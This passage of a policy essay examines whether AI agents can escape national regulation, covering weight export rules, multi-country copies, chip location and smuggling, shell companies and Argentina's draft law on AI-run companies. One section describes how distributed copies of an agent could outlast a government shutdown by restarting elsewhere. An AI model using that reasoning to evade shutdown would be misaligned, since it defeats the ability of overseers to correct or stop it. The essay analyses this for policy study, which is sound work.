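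These comparisons also leave out the agent's own software, or harness, which engineers adjust to the behavior of one model. With a different model, the claims agent might read accident reports just as well but misuse the program that issues payments. The firm would need to run the agent on old claims and compare its decisions with the original ones before trusting it with new claims. That could take days or weeks, far longer than the download but still less time than recruiting and training forty people in another country.

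### Export rules for weights

Governments could try to make the copying itself illegal. The United States and China produce most of the leading models. The United States has no general export control on model weights, and China began requiring companies to register some exports in October 2026.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a category for model weights on the American export control list. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would drop the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the government never enforced it. The Bureau's 2026 regulation took effect on 19 November. It removed the category for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, and put further controls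 on chips and on the remote use of data centers.

The Commerce Department can still act against one company at a time. It stopped access to Fable with a confidential letter telling Anthropic that it now needed a license to send the models abroad or release them to foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for restricting people who only use a model doubtful. American rules treat something as an export when a company releases the technology itself, and a customer who types a question into Fable never sees its weights. The department has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

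The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If customers can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like transferring the technology. But the mere possibility of extraction seems a weak argument. Programmers can, with much effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's human-readable code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

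By contrast, handing over the weights probably does count as a release, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, so the government has a stronger legal case for stopping a company from sending unpublished weights abroad. The government might still face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections either way.

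China has gone further. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, including some used in large models and agents. The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they sell these technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or pass control of them to a foreign owner. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, cites a state-media report that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered.

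The proposal would still let agents operate abroad in many cases. It exempts technology that is already public, and developers who want to publish a restricted model would get a license almost automatically. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, although the developer could get an automatic license for its own overseas cloud. Foreigners could use the model through an app or an online connection without this counting as an export. The United States cut off this kind of remote use in June.

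These export rules make little difference to most agents. An open-weight agent uses a model that is already public, and a closed-weight agent's operator doesn't have the weights to export. The rules mainly affect developers with unpublished weights and anyone who steals those weights. The claims agent's operator could move it to almost any country without an export license for the model.

### Running in several countries at once

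An agent can keep running after its operator copies it abroad, so it could work in Dublin, Singapore and Toronto at the same time if the operator can get chips in each place. The operator could also store spare copies, which requires disk space but no AI chips, and start them only when needed. Being able to copy the agent doesn't settle whether an insurer that hired it would accept a new copy as the same agent.

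Having copies in other countries helps an agent survive an attempt to shut it down. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a group of copies persists if new ones start working faster than others are shut down. If an open-weight agent had ten copies in each of three countries, and one of them, Ireland, shut down its ten in a month, the other twenty copies would have to start ten more to restore the number. They could start all ten outside Ireland, leaving the Irish authorities with nothing to shut down. To stop the agent, Ireland would need help from the other two countries or from the companies that supply it.

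The comparison is less useful when all the copies depend on a single service or record. Thirty copies of an agent that used Fable 5 would all have stopped on 12 June, whatever country they were in. Copies that run an open-weight model may still need a shared record. If copies in Dublin and Singapore both settle claims for one French insurer, each needs a record of what the other has paid, or the insurer may pay twice. The operator can keep duplicates of that record, but they have to match. An enforcer that blocks the connection between the agents can therefore disrupt the business without finding every server.

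Running in more countries also creates more legal ties. A server in Toronto can give Canada a connecting factor that it didn't have while the agent ran only in Dublin. If the Canadian copy breaks a local rule, the authorities can seize the machine and read any unencrypted data on it, possibly including the credentials of the other copies. A firm with branches in three countries has the same problem. An agent's operator can shut down a copy much faster than a firm can close a branch, but must notice the risk before the authorities seize the machine.

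### Sending single tasks abroad

Firms already send work abroad by outsourcing it. The Dublin claims firm could hire a contractor in Manila to read accident reports, but it would need to find one, negotiate a contract, train the staff and check their work, so it would do this only for a large and steady flow of claims. An agent can choose where to process each claim, or even a single step of a claim, and change the location a minute later.

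This matters most for small burdens that depend on where the work happens. Suppose Ireland charged 10 cents for every claim that software processed on an Irish server, and the firm paid €5,000 a year on 50,000 claims. Setting up a contractor abroad for €100,000 would take twenty years to recover, so the firm would keep paying the levy. An agent could send each file to a copy in Singapore instead. At the earlier price of ten cents a gigabyte, sending 50,000 files of 10 megabytes would cost about €50 a year. Each file would take less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 gigabit a second. Even if computing in Singapore were slightly more expensive, the levy would probably raise very little.

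Firms with several sites already have some of this flexibility, as Giroud and Rauh showed in their work on American states. By copying an agent, even a very small business can have sites in a dozen countries and shift work among them without hiring or dismissing anyone. This is probably the clearest way agents are more mobile than firms.

A firm that outsources work usually keeps its duties to customers, and the same is true if it sends tasks to a copy of an agent abroad. The GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad also apply to each file sent to the copy, as they would if the file went to an outsourcing company in Manila. Some steps can't be moved abroad because they have to be done in person, such as inspecting a damaged car.

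Ireland could also redesign its levy, much as California did when it began to base its corporate tax on sales alone. If Ireland charged Irish insurers for every claim that software handled for them, the server's location would not affect the bill.

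## Data centers, chips and electricity as ties to a place

An agent's files can cross a border in minutes, but the agent can run only on suitable chips, which need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. These needs tie a large group of agents to a place more firmly than they tie a single agent. One agent needs part of one server, which its operator can rent in dozens of countries. Ten million agents could need several of the world's largest data centers, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

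### Where the chips are

Companies rarely publish the locations of their chips, so researchers have to infer them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with figures for chips that countries make themselves. Its October 2026 estimate is that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counted individual supercomputers and put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The two methods agree well on the United States but are less reliable on China, where companies disclose little and some chips arrive illegally.

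Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The exact share is uncertain because the data cover chips from five manufacturers and miss some owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

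The remaining hardware is spread over many countries. In a 2025 survey, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford found AI chips in 132 of the 225 public cloud regions they examined, and those 132 regions were in 33 countries. A public cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud company rents out as one location. The survey did not record how many AI chips each region had, so a region with a few hundred counts the same as one with fifty thousand. Somebody who wants to move one agent has many countries to choose from, but the survey gives little indication of how many agents those countries could take in.

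### American companies that run data centers abroad

Moving an agent to a server outside the United States doesn't necessarily put it beyond the American government's reach, because an American company may run the server. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 data center projects outside the United States, some still at the planning stage. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent.

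Suppose the Dublin claims firm moves its agent to a Microsoft data center in Singapore. The server is now outside Ireland, in a building under Singapore's authority, but the United States has the same authority over Microsoft as before. Under a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, a US court can make Microsoft hand over the firm's files wherever they are stored. If the US Treasury put the firm on a sanctions list, Microsoft would have to close the firm's account.

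The 48 percent figure is rough. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and they used investment as a stand-in for computing power. They also couldn't identify the operator for 36 percent of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, American companies accounted for about 75 percent of the value, so their true share could be well above 48 percent.

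Richardson and colleagues also estimate the share of the world's computing that American law could reach. They take an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and add 48 percent of the rest, which gives 76 percent (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The 54 percent covers large data centers of every kind, so Epoch's 72 percent for AI chips is a better starting point for agents. If American companies run 56 percent of the 18 percent of AI computing outside the United States and China, and none in China, the total is about 82 percent (0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56).

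Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that a government's legal claim over a company doesn't guarantee control of its servers, whether the company is based in that country or only operates there. Singapore, for example, could forbid Microsoft to obey an American order, and the two governments would then have to negotiate. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. An agent's operator who wanted to avoid the American and Chinese governments could look to these projects first.

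Even those data centers depend on American companies for new hardware. In every project whose AI chips Richardson and colleagues could identify, at least some were American designs. This gives the US government more power over future deliveries than over installed chips, which keep working even if the supplier stops selling.

The government is using that power more. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 requires licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centers must also check whether people in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, own or control their customers. The Dublin firm could easily pass such a check, but an untethered agent might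 not, since it has no owner to name.

### How many agents fit in one data center

A small commercial data center might have 10 megawatts of power. An H100-generation AI chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so the site can run about 6,700 chips, or 830 servers with eight chips each.

How many agents these servers can handle depends mainly on memory. All the agents on a server share one model, but each also needs space for the text it is working on. Suppose every server runs Mistral Large 4. This leaves 128 gigabytes free if the model is stored at one byte per parameter, and 628 gigabytes at half a byte. If each agent takes up 4 gigabytes, a server can hold 32 agents in the first case and 157 in the second.

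| Bytes per parameter | Agents at once on one server | Agents at once on a 10-megawatt site | Power needed for 10 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 27,000 | 3,750 megawatts |
| 0.5 | 157 | 130,000 | 760 megawatts |

The 4 gigabytes is an assumption, and the real figure varies widely with the model and the length of the task. Memory is probably a tighter limit than speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers generated an average of about 14,800 tokens, or pieces of words, per second. Split among 157 agents, that would be more than 90 tokens per second each, although DeepSeek used additional servers to read the input. The table also counts only agents working at the same moment. If agents spend nine-tenths of their time waiting for emails, payments or people, the site could serve ten times as many.

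The claims firm needs very little hardware or electricity. If its agent takes ten minutes for each of the firm's 50,000 claims a year, the work comes to about 8,300 hours, slightly less than the 8,760 hours in a year. One agent working around the clock could therefore do it all, using about a thirtieth of one server. Even a whole server, rented to handle busy days, would draw only 12 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. No government could keep such an agent in the country by controlling the supply of chips.

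Ten million agents running the one-byte model would need about four data centers the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, while the same number running the compressed model would need most of one. Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center operating in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its computing equipment alone had an estimated 946 megawatts of power in September, roughly a hundred times as much as the small site.

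### Why a mass departure would run out of room

The same shares suggest a limit on how many agents could leave the United States. That country has 72 percent of AI computing power and China has about 10 percent, so all other countries share the remaining 18 percent. If a quarter of the work now done on American chips moved to those other countries, it would need all of their capacity, leaving none for the people who already use it.

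Prices would stop the movement much earlier. Suppose computing costs the same everywhere, and a new American rule costs operators the equivalent of 20 percent of their computing bill. The first operators to leave save nearly the whole 20 percent. As others follow, chip rents rise abroad and fall in the United States, where owners of idle chips cut their prices. Once foreign computing costs 20 percent more than American computing, nobody else gains by leaving. The rule still applies to most agents, though some have left because of its cost.

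Scarce hardware helps a large host such as the United States keep its agents, but it doesn't help a small one such as Ireland. If Ireland had 1 percent of the world's AI computing power and every agent there left, other countries would have to take in only about 1 percent more work, and prices abroad would hardly change. Scarcity also matters only for rules that depend on where an agent runs, not for a levy on insurers like the one described earlier.

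### Chips that cross borders illegally

The limits on room abroad apply only if the chips stay where they are. American export controls could stop an AI company from leaving with its chips. The United States has used them since 2022 to try to keep the best chips out of China, but they have only partly succeeded. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

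Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first began with indictments and press investigations into chips that had gone missing on their way to legal buyers. These cases added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled them up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the amount each sold, which gave about 700,000.

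It is encouraging that the two estimates agree, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators missed. Epoch assumes that investigators found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips. It could not measure this share directly, so it drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the allegations are also unproven. In the largest case, prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China.

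Trade statistics offer some independent support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traced restricted Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia and through purchases by Chinese universities.

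The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a hundred times that of the 10-megawatt site, enough to support roughly 3 to 13 million agents on the assumptions in the table. It is about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3 percent of the world's, and smugglers took two years or more to bring it in. Buyers paid extra for the chips, so the export controls worked somewhat like a steep tax. One dealer resold chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million for $103 million, and another resold $180 million worth for $230 million.

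Chinese companies have also avoided the problem by renting chips that stay abroad. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Singaporean company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. It estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. American law generally allowed the remote use until the November 2026 rule.

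### How Bitcoin miners left China

Bitcoin mining is the best example of a computing industry leaving a country quickly. Miners run specialized computers in a competition to add entries to Bitcoin's public record, and the winner receives new coins. The reward is the same everywhere, so miners look for cheap electricity and tolerant governments. In the spring of 2021, China offered both and hosted 46 percent of the world's mining, according to the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance.

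The Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and several provinces ordered miners to shut down. The network's computing power dropped by 38 percent in June. Cambridge's figures for July and August show no mining in China. From April to August, the American share rose from 17 to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. By the end of the year, the network had regained its earlier computing power.

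The ban drove much of the mining industry out of China in a few months, but it didn't eliminate mining there. In September 2021, Cambridge's estimate of China's share jumped back to 22 percent. Cambridge locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, which are groups of miners that share their rewards. Miners can disguise those addresses, so some had probably stayed in China and hidden their location during the summer.

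Kazakhstan at first welcomed the cryptocurrency miners who moved there, but its grid soon ran short of power, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut them off. Anyone who moves thousands of agents to a small country with cheap electricity runs the same risk.

AI hardware is harder to move than cryptocurrency mining machines. A mining machine works alone, needs only a slow internet connection and can run in a shipping container next to a power station. Large AI systems need fast connections among thousands of chips and often liquid cooling. A government would also be more likely to block the export of advanced AI chips, because it considers them important for national security. But agents don't need a giant system to run. An ordinary data center can house a few eight-chip servers, and a group that small is fairly comparable to mining machines in how easily it can be moved.

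Agents are easier to move than miners were in one respect. A miner who left China had to ship the machines or buy new ones, but an agent's operator can rent a server in Kazakhstan and leave the old one in China for someone else to use.

### New data centers and the wait for electricity

The location of AI computing can change without anyone moving a chip, because companies buy new chips so quickly. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips sold in the latest twelve months would make up 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5).

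This could shift the balance between countries within a year. If only half of the next year's chips went to the United States, its share would fall from 72 to about 59 percent, even if no chips left the country. The rest of the world would have about 41 percent of a much larger total.

The need to build new data centers is not a great obstacle to moving. According to Epoch, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in less than two years. That is much longer than a 13-minute file transfer, but much shorter than the decade over which Giroud and Rauh tracked firms' response to state taxes.

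Getting electricity can take longer. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries. In Ireland, data centers used about 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator cleared new data centers to connect again, on condition that they provide enough generation or storage of their own to match their demand. Richardson and colleagues found delays, cancellations and other serious setbacks at 12 percent of the projects they studied, with above-average rates in countries including Ireland, the Netherlands, France, Japan and Malaysia.

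A country that wants to host many agents must also get the chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the ratio could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. For the next few years, then, a country that wants tens of thousands of advanced chips will mostly need American designs, and in a growing number of countries the seller will need an American license.

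The hardware ties a large population of agents to its current locations for perhaps two years, or longer where electricity is scarce. After that, the five American companies that own most of the chips can have new sites ready in other countries, but they would build them only if customers wanted to run agents there and the US government allowed it.

### Checking where chips are

The American government often doesn't know where exported chips end up. The chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the final user, and most of them never enter the United States. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips. In mid-November 2026 the bill was moving through Congress as part of the annual defense bill. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticizes this route for cutting short the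 debate.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check on AI chips: visits by inspectors, inspections by mail or by video, inventory software, and automatic location methods such as GPS. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that the only methods to meet all the researchers' criteria for accuracy and security were physical inspection and an automatic method that measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server.

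The timing method relies on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 thousandths of a second, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The same reading wouldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or nearby Malaysia.

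In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, the timing method found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The researchers still see serious limitations in the method and recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious readings. Companies have also begun to act before any law requires them to. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced closer oversight of where its chips go and who uses them.

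Location checks could help keep large amounts of computing where governments can reach it by making smuggling riskier, but they would do much less to control a single agent. An enforcer can use a timing signal to confirm that a server is in a licensed data center in Singapore, but would need the data center's customer records or access to the server itself to learn that it is running a claims agent that moved from Dublin last night.

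### Data centers in orbit

Several companies want to put data centers on satellites, where sunlight can supply nearly constant power and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. These would seem to offer agents a place outside every country, though there is still very little computing in orbit. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip, while the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million on the ground, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

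Satellites are also subject to national law. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. An agent on a SpaceX satellite registered in the United States would be under American authority, and the government could order SpaceX to switch it off. Irish police couldn't seize the satellite, but they couldn't seize a server in Tennessee either.

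A small country could offer to register satellites on easy terms, as Panama does with ships. The owner would still need a rocket, and the country it launches from can refuse permission.

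## Legal owners: who holds an agent's property and answers for it

An operator can run an agent on a rented server in Singapore, but the agent cannot rent the server in its own name. No country's law treats an AI agent as a legal person, meaning a human, company or other body that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An agent can therefore do lawful business only through a person or company, and governments can usually act against that owner in ways they can't act against software.

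### Why an agent needs an owner

Software can already make contracts for somebody else. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two computer programs can form a valid contract even if no human reviews it. The contract binds the people or companies using the programs. If the claims agent offers a French driver €3,000 and the driver accepts, the driver has a deal with the insurer, not with the agent.

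Companies have occasionally tried to treat their software as a separate party. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, after it had misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

An agent can't open an ordinary bank account. European banks must identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, the humans who ultimately own or control it. When an agent harms someone, the victim needs a defendant that a court can order to pay, and an agent that owns no property can't be that defendant.

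### If the owner pays, moving the agent changes little

An agent needs an owner, so for rules that work through liability, it is no more mobile than that owner. Suppose the Dublin claims firm moves its agent to Singapore, where the agent makes mistakes that cost a French insurer €300,000. The insurer's contract is with the firm, so it sues the firm. If it wins, an Irish court can take the money from the firm's bank account in Dublin. Moving the agent doesn't change who owes the money or whether the court can collect it.

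The reply doesn't cover rules that depend on where the agent runs, such as the levy on Irish servers described earlier. It is also weaker when the victim has no contract with the firm and has to prove that the firm was careless, because the records needed to prove it may be in Singapore. An Irish court can order the firm to produce them, but only if the firm still has access to them.

A more serious weakness is that an agent, even if it is only as mobile as its owner, can make that owner more mobile. The firm can't easily move its forty employees to Bermuda, because they have homes and families in Dublin. If one person with a laptop and an agent does the same work, that person could leave within a month.

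### Owners that are shell companies

The main objection to the argument is that the owner can be a shell company, which is registered but has hardly any staff or property. Suppose the person in Dublin sets up a Bermuda company that owns the agent and signs the contracts. The company keeps €10,000 in its account and pays out everything else as dividends. If the French insurer wins €300,000 in court, it may collect only the €10,000, because shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts.

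Setting up a shell company anonymously has been fairly easy. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that form companies, in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in the United States. The United States later passed a law requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in America.

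Human businesses have long used shells too. In a case before New York's highest court in 1966, a pedestrian hit by a taxi alleged that one man had divided a fleet of cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court held that this arrangement was not enough to make the man personally liable. It said the legislature could raise the required insurance if it was too low to protect the public.

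So an agent is about as mobile as a shell for keeping an owner's money away from creditors, and so is a firm that uses a shell. A shell could always hold a patent or a bank account, but people had to drive the taxis or read the accident reports, and officials could find and question them. With an agent, a shell can do the claims work without any employees who could testify or report wrongdoing. Dividing the business among a hundred shells would also be much easier with a hundred copies of one agent than with forty people.

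Customers have some protection because they can refuse to deal with a company that couldn't pay for its mistakes. Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance each year of making €2 million worth of errors, and the shell holds only €10,000. The insurer then expects to lose about €99,500 a year (5 percent of €1.99 million) that it could recover from a well-funded contractor. The shell would have to charge that much less, or provide a deposit or insurance. Liability through the owner is least reliable for harm to people who never chose to deal with the shell, such as the victims of an agent that breaks into computers, because they can't bargain in this way.

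Governments can respond by making someone within their jurisdiction liable. New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a person whose health or property is damaged by a defective product can claim from the importer. Courts can also ignore a shell company that its owner has abused, although they do so sparingly.

### A company with no members

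A shell usually still has a human somewhere behind it, however hard to find. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing law might allow a company with nobody behind it at all. Bayern's scheme uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of American company whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in an operating agreement. It works as follows:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
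2. The operating agreement provides that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and that it will continue to exist without members.
3. The person transfers money and the software to the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving a company that has no members and follows the software.

In this scheme, the company is the legal person, but the software decides what the company does. The practical result is much the same as if the software were a legal person itself. The claims agent could sign contracts with insurers in the company's name and keep its fees in the company's account.

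However, LLC laws generally close a company that has lost all its members. Under a model law that many states have adopted, this happens after 90 days without members. Bayern reads the rule as a default that an operating agreement can override, and notes that New York's law lets the agreement set a different period. If that fails, he suggests forming two companies that own each other and then resigning from both.

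Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts would be unlikely to accept this reading. That seems right about the simple version of the scheme. Legislatures let companies go without members for a time so that, for example, a dead owner's heirs could take over, and a judge could easily conclude that the legislatures didn't mean to allow companies that nobody would ever own. Lynn LoPucki disagrees in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. LoPucki also argues that states compete so hard for registrations that it would be virtually impossible for any of them to prevent this, since a company could avoid a new rule by registering somewhere else.

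The departures from Delaware give LoPucki some support, since a few of them were enough to change the law there. But that competition is over rules that depend on where a company is registered. Other states can still regulate the company's dealings with local customers, and banks can refuse to serve it. The US tax authority, for instance, requires a company applying for a tax number to name a human who controls it, and to report any change within 60 days. The founder in Bayern's scheme could get the number before resigning, but would then have no successor to report. Courts do not appear to have tested the scheme.

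Some states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law bars the state's public bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for an AI. These laws probably don't stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person is the company, not the AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 targets the scheme more directly, because it would also bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of companies.

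### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to openly permit some of what Bayern's scheme would do through a loophole. Its draft law, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would replace the country's 1972 company law. The government sent the draft to Congress on 29 May 2026.

Under article 14, any type of company can be an "automated company" if it does its business through AI agents or other autonomous software and needs no employees for its ordinary work. It must declare this in its bylaws and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its agents harm someone, the company is liable with its own property. It doesn't need an office, but without one it must register an electronic address, where official notices are binding, and name the court district whose jurisdiction it accepts.

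The draft doesn't let an AI own the company. Article 1 requires at least one "person" as a member. That member can be another company, so an automated company needs no human shareholders, but it does need a shareholder, contrary to The Next Web's description. The general rules on management also require the manager to be a person. If the manager is a company, it must appoint one human to do the job, and both the managing company and whoever represents it are liable for what that human does.

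The draft also creates a separate form for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which run partly or wholly on rules written in software, usually on a blockchain. A DAO is closer to a company that runs itself, but it still needs the human representative and the promoter, or founder, mentioned earlier. The promoter's unlimited liability covers only the debts of setting up the company, and it ends once the company is registered and takes over those debts. The draft requires only that the promoter be a "person", so another company might qualify. If money-laundering law requires the DAO to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, one of its human representatives must also serve as compliance officer.

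A DAO's software must also ensure that only identified people or companies can acquire shares. If someone changes the software to remove that check, the company dissolves once the change is registered.

These requirements leave little liability with humans. A DAO's representative is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of power, or a breach of the law, the bylaws or instructions. Managers of ordinary companies are also liable for negligence, but they don't guarantee the company's debts. Members choose the amount of capital, and one single-member company may own another. An Argentine automated company could therefore be a shell company owned by another shell company, with a human manager who has taken care and so owes nothing to the people the company harms.

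The draft has some rules against abuse. Courts may ignore the separation between a company and its members if someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud. However, courts should apply this exception narrowly under the draft. Frontmen and hidden partners face unlimited liability once the company's own property runs out, but a court has to discover them first.

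Milei defends the bill by arguing that AI agents will do business anyway, and that regulators can deal more easily with a named company than with software that has no company behind it. This argument fits poorly with his promise to spare AI "premature and poorly understood regulation" (quoted in The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal*, 2026), because a named company helps a regulator only if there are rules to apply to it.

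Harari argues that removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of gap that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early company with shareholders. According to The Next Web, Harari answered that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

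As written, the draft supports Milei's claim that people could sue the company and that a court could dissolve it if its main business were crime. The gap Harari identifies remains when the company has little money and its human managers did nothing wrong. Compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement could narrow this gap, but article 14 contains neither.

The bill has moved slowly. In June Federico Sturzenegger, the minister who designed it, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). The committee's work stalled, then resumed in August. Ricardo Nissen, who used to run the company registry in Buenos Aires, told the committee that the bill would make companies a trap and a setting for dishonest conduct, and would make the rich richer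 while workers gained nothing, according to La Prensa's *Senado* (2026). At that point senators expected at least two more hearings before the committee could report. The bill had not become law by 27 September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported further criticism from legal experts.

No vote had been reported by early December 2026. The law would take effect 180 days after publication, so even if Congress passed it that month, nobody could form an automated company under it before June 2027. A rival bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies but require at least one responsible human living in Argentina. That would give Argentine courts a responsible person within their jurisdiction, but it would make Argentina less attractive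 to owners who want to avoid that.

### Whether other countries must recognize an AI-run company

An Argentine company would be of little use to the claims agent if French and German courts treated it as nonexistent. No worldwide treaty obliges countries to recognize each other's companies, but most do. Irish and English courts, for example, usually ask only whether the company validly exists under the law of the place that registered it. Under a 1979 convention, several Latin American countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, must recognize each other's commercial companies. But none has to give a foreign company greater powers than its own companies have, and each can refuse to apply foreign law that clearly violates its public policy.

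German courts are stricter with most companies from outside the EU. They apply the law of the place where managers actually run the company. If a manager in Munich ran an Argentine claims company, a German court could treat it as a partnership or, if it had one member, as that member's own business. Either way, the members would lose limited liability. It is less clear what a court would do if software made every decision on servers in three countries. The court might look for the human manager whom Argentine law requires.

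Companies from inside the EU have much stronger rights. A Danish couple registered a company called Centros in Britain, then an EU member, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner. They wanted to do business only in Denmark. In 1999 the EU's highest court ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch for that reason, though it could still act against fraud. *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (Becht, Mayer and Wagner, 2008) showed that tens of thousands of small businesses from other EU countries registered in Britain over the following years.

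If one EU member created an automated company like Argentina's, the other 26 would probably have to recognize it in most cases. That would matter more to a small business in Dublin than any law Argentina passes.

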